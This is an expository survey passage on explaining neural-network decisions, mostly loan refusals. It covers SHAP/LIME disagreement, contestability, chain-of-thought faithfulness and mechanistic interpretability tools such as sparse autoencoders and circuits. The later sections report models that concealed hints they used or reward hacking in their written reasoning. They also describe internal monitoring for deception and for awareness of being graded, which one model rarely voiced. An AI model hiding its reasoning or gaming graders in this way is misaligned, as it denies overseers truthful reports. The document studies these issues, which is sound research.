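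An explanation can also describe the network accurately but mislead people about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence that LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals all assign importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose applicants report higher incomes in December because of bonuses, and the network uses the month to correct for this. The month alone does not predict default, but the network uses it, so an explanation that mentions it is faithful. An applicant who reads that applying in December counted against her may still wrongly conclude that the bank thinks December applicants are worse risks.

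### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found the methods disagreed. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation and weighed against it according to another.

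To measure the problem, the researchers applied six methods to the same predictions. These were LIME, a version of SHAP, and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. The data included defendants scored by COMPAS (seven inputs), 1,000 German loan applicants (20 inputs), news articles and photographs. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of inputs that two explanations have in common among their k most important:

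feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

Stricter measures also require the inputs to have the same rank, or to push the decision in the same direction.

For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for a number of defendants. Disagreement was generally greater on the German loans, and for the news articles most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the leading words the same rank. Feature agreement looked better on the COMPAS data, partly because two lists of five inputs chosen from seven must share at least three, so the measure cannot fall below 0.6. The results for photographs depended on whether the methods scored patches of an image or single pixels. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two of the gradient methods, which score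 pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Random sampling explains little of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. The disagreement also doesn't prove that any of the explanations is wrong. In the LIME example above, debts had no effect within four points of the applicant's own figure, but SHAP would count them as raising her risk above the average, and both explanations would be correct. But the applicant can't tell from a letter headed "reasons for our decision" which of these effects the lender measured.

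The lender has to choose a method, but there is no accepted way to do so. In a second study, the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When SHAP was one of the two, they chose it about two-thirds of the time. Popoola and Sheppard report that a lender can also manipulate such explanations to hide discrimination, so an inspector should not accept them as proof that a model is fair.

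*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them. The lender would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, and the training may be an improvement if it makes the network simpler. But methods that agree can still explain the network incorrectly, since they can share the same mistake.

Retraining can also change explanations. *Signal or noise?* examined networks that classify electrocardiograms and differed only in the random numbers used in training. All were accurate, but their explanations of the same recordings had an average correlation of only 0.52. The explanations may have varied because the networks worked differently, which would be model multiplicity and not a fault in the explanation method. Either way, a customer who reapplies to a bank after it retrains its network may be refused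 again and given different reasons.

### What a list of credits cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether people can use SHAP credits to predict how a network would respond to a change in one input. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of the inputs, each input's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity along a path from a reference case to the applicant. The theorem does not cover LIME.

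Suppose someone wants to know whether the score rises or falls with income near a particular applicant. Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of answering "rises" when it does rise, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance of answering "falls" when it does fall. For any rule that relies only on the credits, the theorem gives

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, which is as good as this limit allows.

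Completeness requires the credits to add up to the applicant's score minus the average score, so if a model has only one input, that input receives the whole difference. Suppose two models use only income, both score an income of €30,000 at 0.70, and both average 0.50 over all applicants. Income receives a credit of 0.20 in each. Yet near €30,000, one model's score could rise with income while the other's falls, as long as their scores for much richer or poorer people keep both averages at 0.50. Neural networks are flexible enough to behave this way, so the credit does not show whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score.

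The theorem concerns guarantees for every model in a large class, so it leaves open how often SHAP misleads in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance. For a family of simple curves with one randomly chosen coefficient, they proved that the sign of the credit gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (including credit approvals) and three of images. For 20 cases per network, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range to find the true effect. In almost all the tests, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

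Some of this failure comes from how Bilodeau and colleagues interpreted the credits. In one test, they took a positive credit to mean that raising the input would raise the score, and a negative credit to mean the opposite. But in a straight-line model whose score rises with income, SHAP gives everyone with a below-average income a negative credit, even though raising their income would raise their score. SHAP credits don't show the effect of raising an input, though Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses them in a similar way. Their other test avoids this objection because they used only the size of the credit to judge whether the network responded to an input at all, and SHAP still did poorly.

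The proof needs only models made of a few straight segments, so the theorem is more surprising than *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests. *Sum-of-Parts* calls it unsurprising because nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. It adds an impossibility result for even simpler functions with one group of correlated inputs, and recommends giving credit to groups of inputs. In the loan example, income and payment history would together receive 0.50, which is exactly what they add, and the applicant would lose the separate figures, which were misleading.

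Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the network many times to answer it. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether an input has any effect within a range of width δ. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, and ε is the smallest effect worth finding, then n runs at random points detect a real effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

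and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. The number grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, and for ten inputs it is about 20,000. An inspector's computer could manage that easily. A refused applicant normally has no access to the network at all.

### Grounds for overturning a refusal

Applicants who accept a loan refusal want to know what to change, but those who think it was a mistake need evidence against it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations do not supply this evidence. They distinguish a refusal that is wrong because the applicant would in fact repay from one that is wrong because the information about her justifies a loan at the level of risk the bank has chosen to accept.

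Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved a rejected loan applicant with €100 more income. She objects that two people so alike should get the same answer. If she is right, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the hypothetical approval and not her refusal. Or suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. If common sense is right that it should not, and LIME's linear approximation fits the network well enough, the network's estimate must be wrong for somebody similar to her. The error may still not affect her own estimate, or may be too small to change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove both points as theorems and give counterexamples to any stronger conclusion. Most models are wrong somewhere, so a bank has little reason to reverse a decision on such evidence. If her common sense is mistaken, the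 explanation gives her no evidence of an error at all.

They propose three kinds of evidence that would do more:

- **Conflicting models.** The bank trains many models by the same process and reports how they divide on her case. If 65 refuse her and 35 approve, a model drawn at random from that process has at least a 35% chance of deciding her case wrongly.
- **Wrong data.** The bank shows her the data it used and lets her run the model with corrected values. If her true figures bring approval, the refusal fails by the bank's own standard.
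- **Information the model never had.** She might have a signed contract for a better job, which no input records.

The evidence from conflicting models is weaker than it may seem, because the guaranteed chance of error is the smaller of the two shares and so can never exceed 50%. Such evidence can show that a refusal was close to arbitrary, which is a good reason for a person to look at the file, but it cannot establish that approval was right. Wrong data is the most practical of the three because both sides can check it. New information is the most flexible, but the bank has no model that includes it, so the two sides end up negotiating. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three, through the rights to contest a decision and express a point of view. They admit that banks would face extra costs and might have to reveal commercial secrets.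 No judgment they cite requires a bank to train rival models.

In an influential 2017 proposal, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued for using counterfactuals to explain decisions without opening the black box. In a passage that Huang and Grote quote, they wrote that counterfactuals offer "valuable information for data subjects to exercise their right to contest". Huang and Grote partly agree. They ask only for enough information to trigger a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing the decision. This difference in standard explains much of the apparent conflict.

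The case for counterfactual explanations is strongest when they reveal discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, all else equal, he does not need to show that the model misjudged his ability, because the dependence on race is itself wrong. The counterfactual proves that dependence in his own case. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical grounds aside, so their theorems do not count against this use. However, a counterfactual shows discrimination directly only when race is an input. If the model instead relies on a proxy for race, such as a postcode, the applicant would have to know which input to change.

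A rejected job applicant also has to receive the right counterfactual. An employer could truthfully tell him only that he would have got the interview with a doctorate. Checking for discrimination takes many counterfactuals, because a model might reject a black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or a black man, but would have accepted as a white man. With three protected characteristics, there are already seven combinations to test, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value. If a bank has recorded an applicant's debts wrongly, a counterfactual about her job will not alert her to the error as one about her debts would. Huang and Grote conclude that showing people their records is a simpler way to reveal such errors.

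Their remedy is to let people query the model with a limited number of their own questions, helped by a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit protects other people's data and makes the model harder to copy. Freiesleben and colleagues, who take the opposite side of the argument, make nearly the same proposal. They also want applicants to be able to run the model on alternative inputs. The two papers are most persuasive here, because an applicant who can ask about her own suspicions depends much less on the lender's choice of explanation. However, somebody would have to pay for the case workers.

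### Explanation and justification

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, makes the more basic objection that a bank that sends customers the output of LIME or SHAP may comply with the law on paper while telling them nothing they can use. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction". Developers designed these methods to find faults in models, and in earlier experiments, lawyers who saw such explanations did not know how to interpret them. Górski argues that a bank should explain its decisions as a judge does, by setting out the facts, the legal rules and the argument that connects them. Nobody expects a judge to describe the activity of neurons during a trial. Górski finds support in Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires an explanation of the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic.

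This is right about what the reader needs, but someone could write a convincing justification for a refusal without knowing what the network did. If a refusal letter gives the applicant's high debts relative to her income as the reason, and the network actually refused her because of her address, the letter is worse than a confusing table of SHAP values. Both American law and the CJEU require reasons that match what the lender actually did. A justification therefore still needs evidence that it matches how the network reached its decision, and that evidence has to come from technical methods of some kind.

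Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, doubt that machine explanations can serve the purposes that reasons serve in law. They identify four: to improve the decision, to let people challenge it, to respect the people involved as rational agents, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. An official who must write down reasons tends to decide more carefully, but a network computes the same output whether or not anyone explains it later. In their view, explanations for end users serve only the last purpose, so they may persuade people to accept decisions without improving them. This argument overlooks the people who build and approve the system. A bank that expects to explain every refusal may drop an input it would be embarrassed to disclose. The warning about persuasion is harder to dismiss, especially now that software can write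 fluent reasons for almost any decision.

### Language models that write out their reasoning

Górski suggests that a language model could turn technical output into a readable justification, with a layer of fixed rules to limit its errors. Many language models also produce reasons for their own answers. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and it looks like a record of how they reached the answer. Researchers test whether that record is accurate by giving the model a multiple-choice question with a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user. If the cue changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the cue.

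In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful texts were longer than the faithful ones, so length is not a sign that a text is faithful. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. A model that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

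Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method mattered more than its size. The type of hint also mattered, with models acknowledging a user's suggestion in 53.9% of cases. These percentages are imprecise because deciding whether a text "acknowledges" a hint takes judgment. Three automatic classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

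Users often see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases from the same experiment and found that they diverged over the hint in 55.4%. The rate was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, whose reasoning had been the most faithful of the 12. If a bank used such a model to assess loan files, an inspector who read the stored reasoning might learn what had influenced a decision, but an applicant who saw only the answer would not. The comparison includes every case where the model gave the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Some of those mistakes may have had nothing to do with the hint, so the true rate is uncertain.

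A hint test covers only the influences that researchers plant. A broader test asks whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the procedure in two phases. A predictor P first sees a question x, the model's answer y and a new question x′, and guesses the model's answer to x′. Then P guesses again with the explanation e as well:

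first guess = P(x, y, x′)
second guess = P(x, y, e, x′)

The explanation is useful to the extent that the second guesses are more accurate than the first.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's behavior. They used yes-or-no questions that call for some factual reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and then varied the wording. With explanations, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and about 15 for a stronger one. Chains of thought and justifications written after the answer helped almost equally. Part of the gain may come from predictors guessing more often. Without explanations, the weaker predictor was right on only 40.5% of one set of yes-or-no questions, which is below chance and suggests that it often declined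 to answer.

*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) reports much less encouraging results. Five language models tried to predict other models' behaviour using explanations of mistakes and unusual responses to open-ended requests. Ordinary explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one very large, did not improve the predictions. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

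The two results probably differ because the tasks differ. When a model answers a factual question in the expected way, its explanation contains the relevant facts, which a weak predictor can use but a strong predictor mostly has already. Mistakes and odd behaviour are harder to predict from facts alone, and an inspector investigating a wrongful refusal would need to understand them. To check whether a written reason matches the computation that produced the answer, the inspector would have to compare it with evidence other than more text, such as the circuits inside the network.

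## Reading the network's internal mechanisms

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals describe how a network's output responds to its input, and a language model's written reasons are only more output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computation that turns input into output. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the goal as turning learned weights into algorithms or pseudocode that people can understand. Researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal by interfering with the parts. If the proposal fails the test, they start again. Complete success would give an inspector an exact account of the whole model, but in practice researchers explain one behaviour at a time, mostly in language models.

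A well-studied example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A person would recall that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Both methods give the same answer, but a model that first identifies the state is more likely to be right about a small town that its training data rarely mention.

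### Finding features

At each of its layers, a language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of several thousand numbers. These numbers are the model's internal activity. Early studies of neural networks examined this kind of activity one unit, or neuron, at a time, checking which inputs activated it. They found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many patterns.

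A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find these patterns, which they call features. It rewrites the activity x as a sum of a few features:

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_n·d_n

Here d_j is the pattern, or direction, of feature j, and z_j is how strongly that feature is active. The number of features n is often 16 to 64 times the length of x. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, which training minimises on average over many texts:

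‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_n|)

The first term penalises errors in reproducing x. The second penalises activity in the features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first and four of the second reproduce x exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five units of the third also reproduce it exactly, with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single feature.

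A researcher or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and names it, for example "places in Texas". The name is a hypothesis, because the loss does not measure meaning. It also does not measure what later layers do with x, as Dhor and Chen (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Structure*.

### Linking the parts into a circuit

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the Dallas question through a language model using a related kind of learned feature. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the trace on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model with downloadable weights. They used the model's neurons directly instead of an SAE, but the other steps are the same with either.

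They first estimated how much each neuron v contributed to the answer:

contribution of v = v(x) × ∂s/∂v

Here v(x) is the neuron's activity on this question, s is the total score the model gives to its five most likely next words, and the derivative measures how fast s changes with v. A neuron with an activity of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 contributes 0.6. Arora and colleagues calculated the derivative on a simplified copy of the network that behaves the same way on this one question. They kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of s, except for a few they excluded by hand, which left 257. A similar calculation for pairs of neurons gives the links between them.

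They then read automatically generated descriptions of the neurons, picked 23 that seemed meaningful, and sorted these into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those in the 2025 study, although that study examined a different model. But the labels fit loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

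### Switching parts off and swapping their activity

The contributions are estimates, so researchers check them by intervening in the network. In ablation, they switch a part off by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many texts. In activation patching, they run the model on one question, x′, and insert the activity that a part k had on another question, x. The effect of the part is

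Δ(k) = F(x′ with k's activity from x) − F(x′)

where F is a score such as the model's preference for "Austin" over "Sacramento". If the model works through the state, inserting the "Texas" activity from the Dallas question into a question about Oakland should raise this score. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that the choice of the second question can produce spurious effects, and that a different score can change which parts appear most important.

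Arora and colleagues used a third kind of intervention, called steering, in which they multiplied the activity of a whole group of neurons by a number between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Steering changed the model's first choice in the expected way for every group except "state", where it changed nothing. They also tried 50 questions of the same type, and in most of them, steering a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. These results are good evidence that the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin, but weaker evidence that the six groups are the whole mechanism, since 234 of the 257 neurons are in none of them.

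### How much the circuit reproduces

Researchers measure a circuit's fidelity with two numbers. Let s(M) be the score of the full model, s(C) the score when everything outside the circuit is off, s(R) the score when only the circuit is off, and s(∅) the score when everything is off. Then, with each score averaged over the test inputs,

faithfulness = [s(C) − s(∅)] / [s(M) − s(∅)]
completeness = [s(R) − s(∅)] / [s(M) − s(∅)]

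A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, a model might score the correct verb 4 points above the incorrect one, with the gap falling to 0 when all its components are turned off. If the circuit alone produces a gap of 3.2 points, its faithfulness is 0.8. If the rest of the model still produces a gap of 1 point with the circuit turned off, the circuit's completeness is 0.25, so it leaves out components that can produce a quarter of the effect.

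Arora and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses "is" or "are" to match the subject of a sentence. About 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000, came close to perfect on both measures. But both measures are averages, so a circuit that exaggerates the model's preference on half the sentences and understates it on the other half can still have a faithfulness of 1.

Circuits made of SAE features also leave some of the network's activity unexplained, because the SAE never reproduces that activity exactly. Researchers add the missing part back as an "error term", which has no interpretation. Neurons need no error term and gave circuits about as small as SAE features did, so Arora and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a new kind of learned feature should first compare it with plain neurons.

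### Language models in 2026

Opinion about whether single neurons can be interpreted is changing quickly. In 2023, a project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons by its most generous measure. The project's founder, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports much better results with newer tools and models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that look muddled started with one meaning and spread to related ones. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

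Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and accepts that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one includes and what counts as a single job. In a related Goodfire result, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In the blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) discusses that result and adds that outsiders cannot tell whether these techniques work on commercial models with unpublished designs.

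Even a correct label for every neuron would not explain a decision, because an inspector also needs to know how the neurons combine on a given input. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Some newer tools explain only part of the computation. Anthropic's Jacobian lens translates the activity at a middle layer into the concepts it represents, so on the Dallas question it might show "Texas" before the model answers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that reveals these intermediate steps more reliably, though they present it as preliminary.

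Developers already use some of these methods to assess new models. In April 2026, Anthropic included a chapter on model internals in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the company trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and found features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". An automated system sampled transcripts from the model's training and monitored features for deception, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking. *Section 4b*, a companion summary, explains that reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly.

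Such monitoring can reveal things that the model's text omits. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that about 24% of training episodes in certain coding tasks with a high risk of cheating the grader showed internal signs of awareness of being graded. The model almost never put this awareness into words. It affected how the model presented its work, but not the code itself. The figure is informative only if the internal signs have been interpreted correctly.

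### Whether the features belong to the network

Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE by training them on artificial activity built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Each SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity (its explained variance), but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common. When every direction was equally common, the best SAE found 99.9% of them, while another found only 3 and still explained about 67% of the variation.

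The researchers then tested SAEs on real language models, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the feature directions kept their random starting values. In the second, the patterns that activate each feature stayed random. In the third, the directions could move only a limited distance from a random start.

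| Test | Ordinary SAE | Handicapped SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores barely distinguish an SAE that was free to learn from one that was not, so a developer cannot use them to prove that a feature called "deception" detects deception. Ordinary SAE features may still be meaningful, because even the third version could learn a good deal. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have 36% of its squared length perpendicular to where it started. Lan and colleagues recommend also applying the same method to a network with random or shuffled weights. If the features look equally convincing there, their appearance is not evidence about the trained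 network.

SAEs also vary between runs. Dhor and Chen cite several studies in which SAEs with different random starts or different numbers of features found materially different features in the same activity. They instead treat the model's layers as steps in time and estimate a set of numbers that characterize the model. They prove that, under certain assumptions, these numbers do not depend on the analyst's choice of features, so two inspectors with enough data should agree within a known margin. The numbers work as a fingerprint of the model but do not show what it computes. They were also worse than a standard statistical summary at predicting the effect of switching off parts of the model.

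### Would two inspectors file the same finding?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether competent analysts who study the same network with the same software would reach compatible conclusions. The study used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and a standard task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Before the main experiment, Mahale publicly registered the analysis plan and the thresholds for judging the results. The plan varied seven choices an analyst has to make, and every option came from published software.

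| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Quantity used to score the network's connections | 7 |
| Way of switching off a connection | 7 |
| Altered sentences that supply replacement activity | 4, for the five switching methods that need them |
| Measure of the circuit's performance | 4 |
| Threshold that determines the circuit's size | 3 |
| Wording of the test sentences | 2 |
| Random sample of sentences | 5 |

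These options give 18,480 combinations. One of the seven scoring quantities made the software crash, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those, and the other 7,561 analyses produced a circuit.

A fixed program then converted each circuit into a statement that a provider might put in its Annex IV documentation. The main version, for the people who oversee the system, gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale also tested shorter and longer versions, and a set of statements based on Article 86 of the AI Act for people affected by a decision. Mahale used a fixed program rather than a language model because a language model's variability would have been impossible to separate from that of the circuits.

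Let N be the number of analyses and n_c the number that gave statement c. Mahale calculated

flip rate F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]
modal share π* = largest n_c / N

F is the chance that two analyses picked at random give different statements. A finding is "filable" at tolerance α if π* ≥ 1 − α. With a tolerance of 20%, for example, at least 80% of the defensible analyses must give the same statement.

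The flip rate was 73.2%, and the most common statement had a share of only 41.1%. The finding therefore failed at all three tolerances in the plan (5%, 10% and 20%). The most common statement described a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next, with 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. Even the simplest statement for affected people, which had two possible versions, reached only 72.9% agreement.

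Standardising even the most influential choice, the measure of performance, lowered the flip rate only to 59.4%. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, analyses still disagreed about the location 27.1% of the time, above the 20% threshold in the plan. The analyses also found different mechanisms, rather than one mechanism described in different ways. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and two circuits agreed about which sentences they got right hardly more often than chance. The discovered circuits did contain some information, since at equal size the main statement flipped 27.5% of the time for them and 42.3% for random circuits.

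The headline figure probably overstates how much careful inspectors would disagree. A third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten of the network's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits completed about 51% of sentences correctly, little better than guessing between the two names. A competent analyst would notice this before filing. But poor circuits do not explain all the disagreement, because the flip rate was still 51% among circuits with 1,000 connections.

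The criterion is also easy to meet with a vague statement. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections produced the same statement, presumably because a circuit that large involves nearly every part of the network. A provider could reach full agreement by filing a statement that is true of any circuit. A regulator who adopted the criterion would also have to specify how informative the statement must be.

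The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but has not yet run it. Until there are results for larger models, regulators have reason to ask for evidence of agreement before they accept a circuit as documentation, but not to conclude that circuits can never serve as documentation.

### The case for partial tools

A complete account of the network is no longer the main goal of two leading interpretability teams. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of incidents, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey,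 2026). Lindsey argues that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The argument is sound when the purpose is to find problems. Suppose 2% of all training transcripts contain deception, but 30% of the transcripts flagged by a feature do. Staff who read the flagged transcripts will find fifteen times as many cases as they would by reading the same number at random, whatever the feature represents. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence, reassuring only if the developer knows how many cases the feature misses. In the experiment with artificial data, SAEs mostly missed the rare directions. Partial tools can therefore help a developer investigate a model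 even if they don't give an inspector grounds to certify it.

### Making findings reviewable

Lan and colleagues proposed in June 2026 that researchers review interpretability findings continuously, in addition to peer review before publication. Their main example is two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later concluded that both were partly right, but that their different methods made them impossible to compare.

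The proposal has three parts. On a public platform, researchers could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, which are now scattered across forums and chat servers. Experts would turn the recurring lessons into guidelines. A guideline on SAE features, for instance, might require researchers to check how often a feature stays inactive when the concept it supposedly represents is present. Lan and colleagues do not want the guidelines to become a checklist that certifies a study as correct. A tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so readers could see which claims to reconsider if one of these fails.

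The platform would suit models that anyone can download. Outsiders cannot replicate a finding about a bank's private network, so an inspector with access would have to repeat the analysis, or require the bank to run the full range of defensible analyses and report how many agree. Under Mahale's criterion, the company declares that range, and it could choose a narrow one to get the agreement it wants. Guidelines from independent experts would make choosing a narrow range harder.

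### Predictions about untested inputs

Knowing a network's mechanism makes its behavior more foreseeable if it lets someone predict how the network will treat inputs that nobody has tried. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers rarely test this and usually predict the effect of an intervention inside the network instead. One exception they cite is a 2026 study in which Gurnee and colleagues inspected a model's attention patterns, which show which earlier parts of the text it draws on. They proposed a specific way the model would fail, then built an input that confirmed the prediction.

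Li and colleagues trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. One rule required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a second also required correct nesting. Every training string either satisfied both rules or broke both. The string ")(" satisfies only the first rule, because it has one bracket of each kind but they are not correctly nested. All the networks classified strings like those in training almost perfectly, but on strings that satisfied only the first rule, some networks followed the first rule and others the second.

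The researchers then tried to predict which rule a network would follow from its attention patterns on familiar strings alone. In some networks, part of the attention mechanism tracked the points at which closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. These networks usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. Yet when the researchers switched off these parts, they found that some had been working against the nesting rule. The attention pattern helped predict the rule even where it did not implement the rule. The effect of switching off a part on familiar strings was also only weakly related to the effect on new ones, so an ablation test on familiar inputs may be a poor guide to what the part does elsewhere.

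Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, had more success with parts that do cause the behaviour. In one of their five tasks, a language model decides whether an item's price falls between two limits. The researchers located the internal activity that carries the result of this comparison on ordinary prompts. For an unfamiliar prompt, such as one with a lira sign in place of the dollar sign, they copied that activity into runs on ordinary prompts and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it had to the unfamiliar one. If it did, the model was probably using its usual mechanism and was more likely to be right. Across the tasks, this method separated right answers from wrong ones better than earlier methods, with an average improvement of 13.84% in AUC-ROC, a standard measure of ranking accuracy.

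The method must run the model on the new input first, so it estimates whether an existing answer is right rather than forecasting the answer. A lender using a language model to read loan files could still use the check to decide which files to send to staff.

Some of the bracket networks followed neither rule on the new strings. They classified each string by its first bracket alone, accepting any that began with an opening one, although this method would not have classified the familiar strings correctly. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A credit model could contain a similar remnant. An inspector who studied it only on past applications might describe its mechanism correctly for those cases and still be wrong about how the model will treat next year's applicants.

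## What testing can predict

People can test a network without understanding how it works. A lender, for example, can run its network on thousands of applications, count the failures and estimate how often it will fail next month. This gives a failure rate but does not identify which applications the network will get wrong. A guarantee for every possible input would require a mathematical proof. But a regulator often wants to know the rate, and it is easy to calculate how many tests are needed to establish it.

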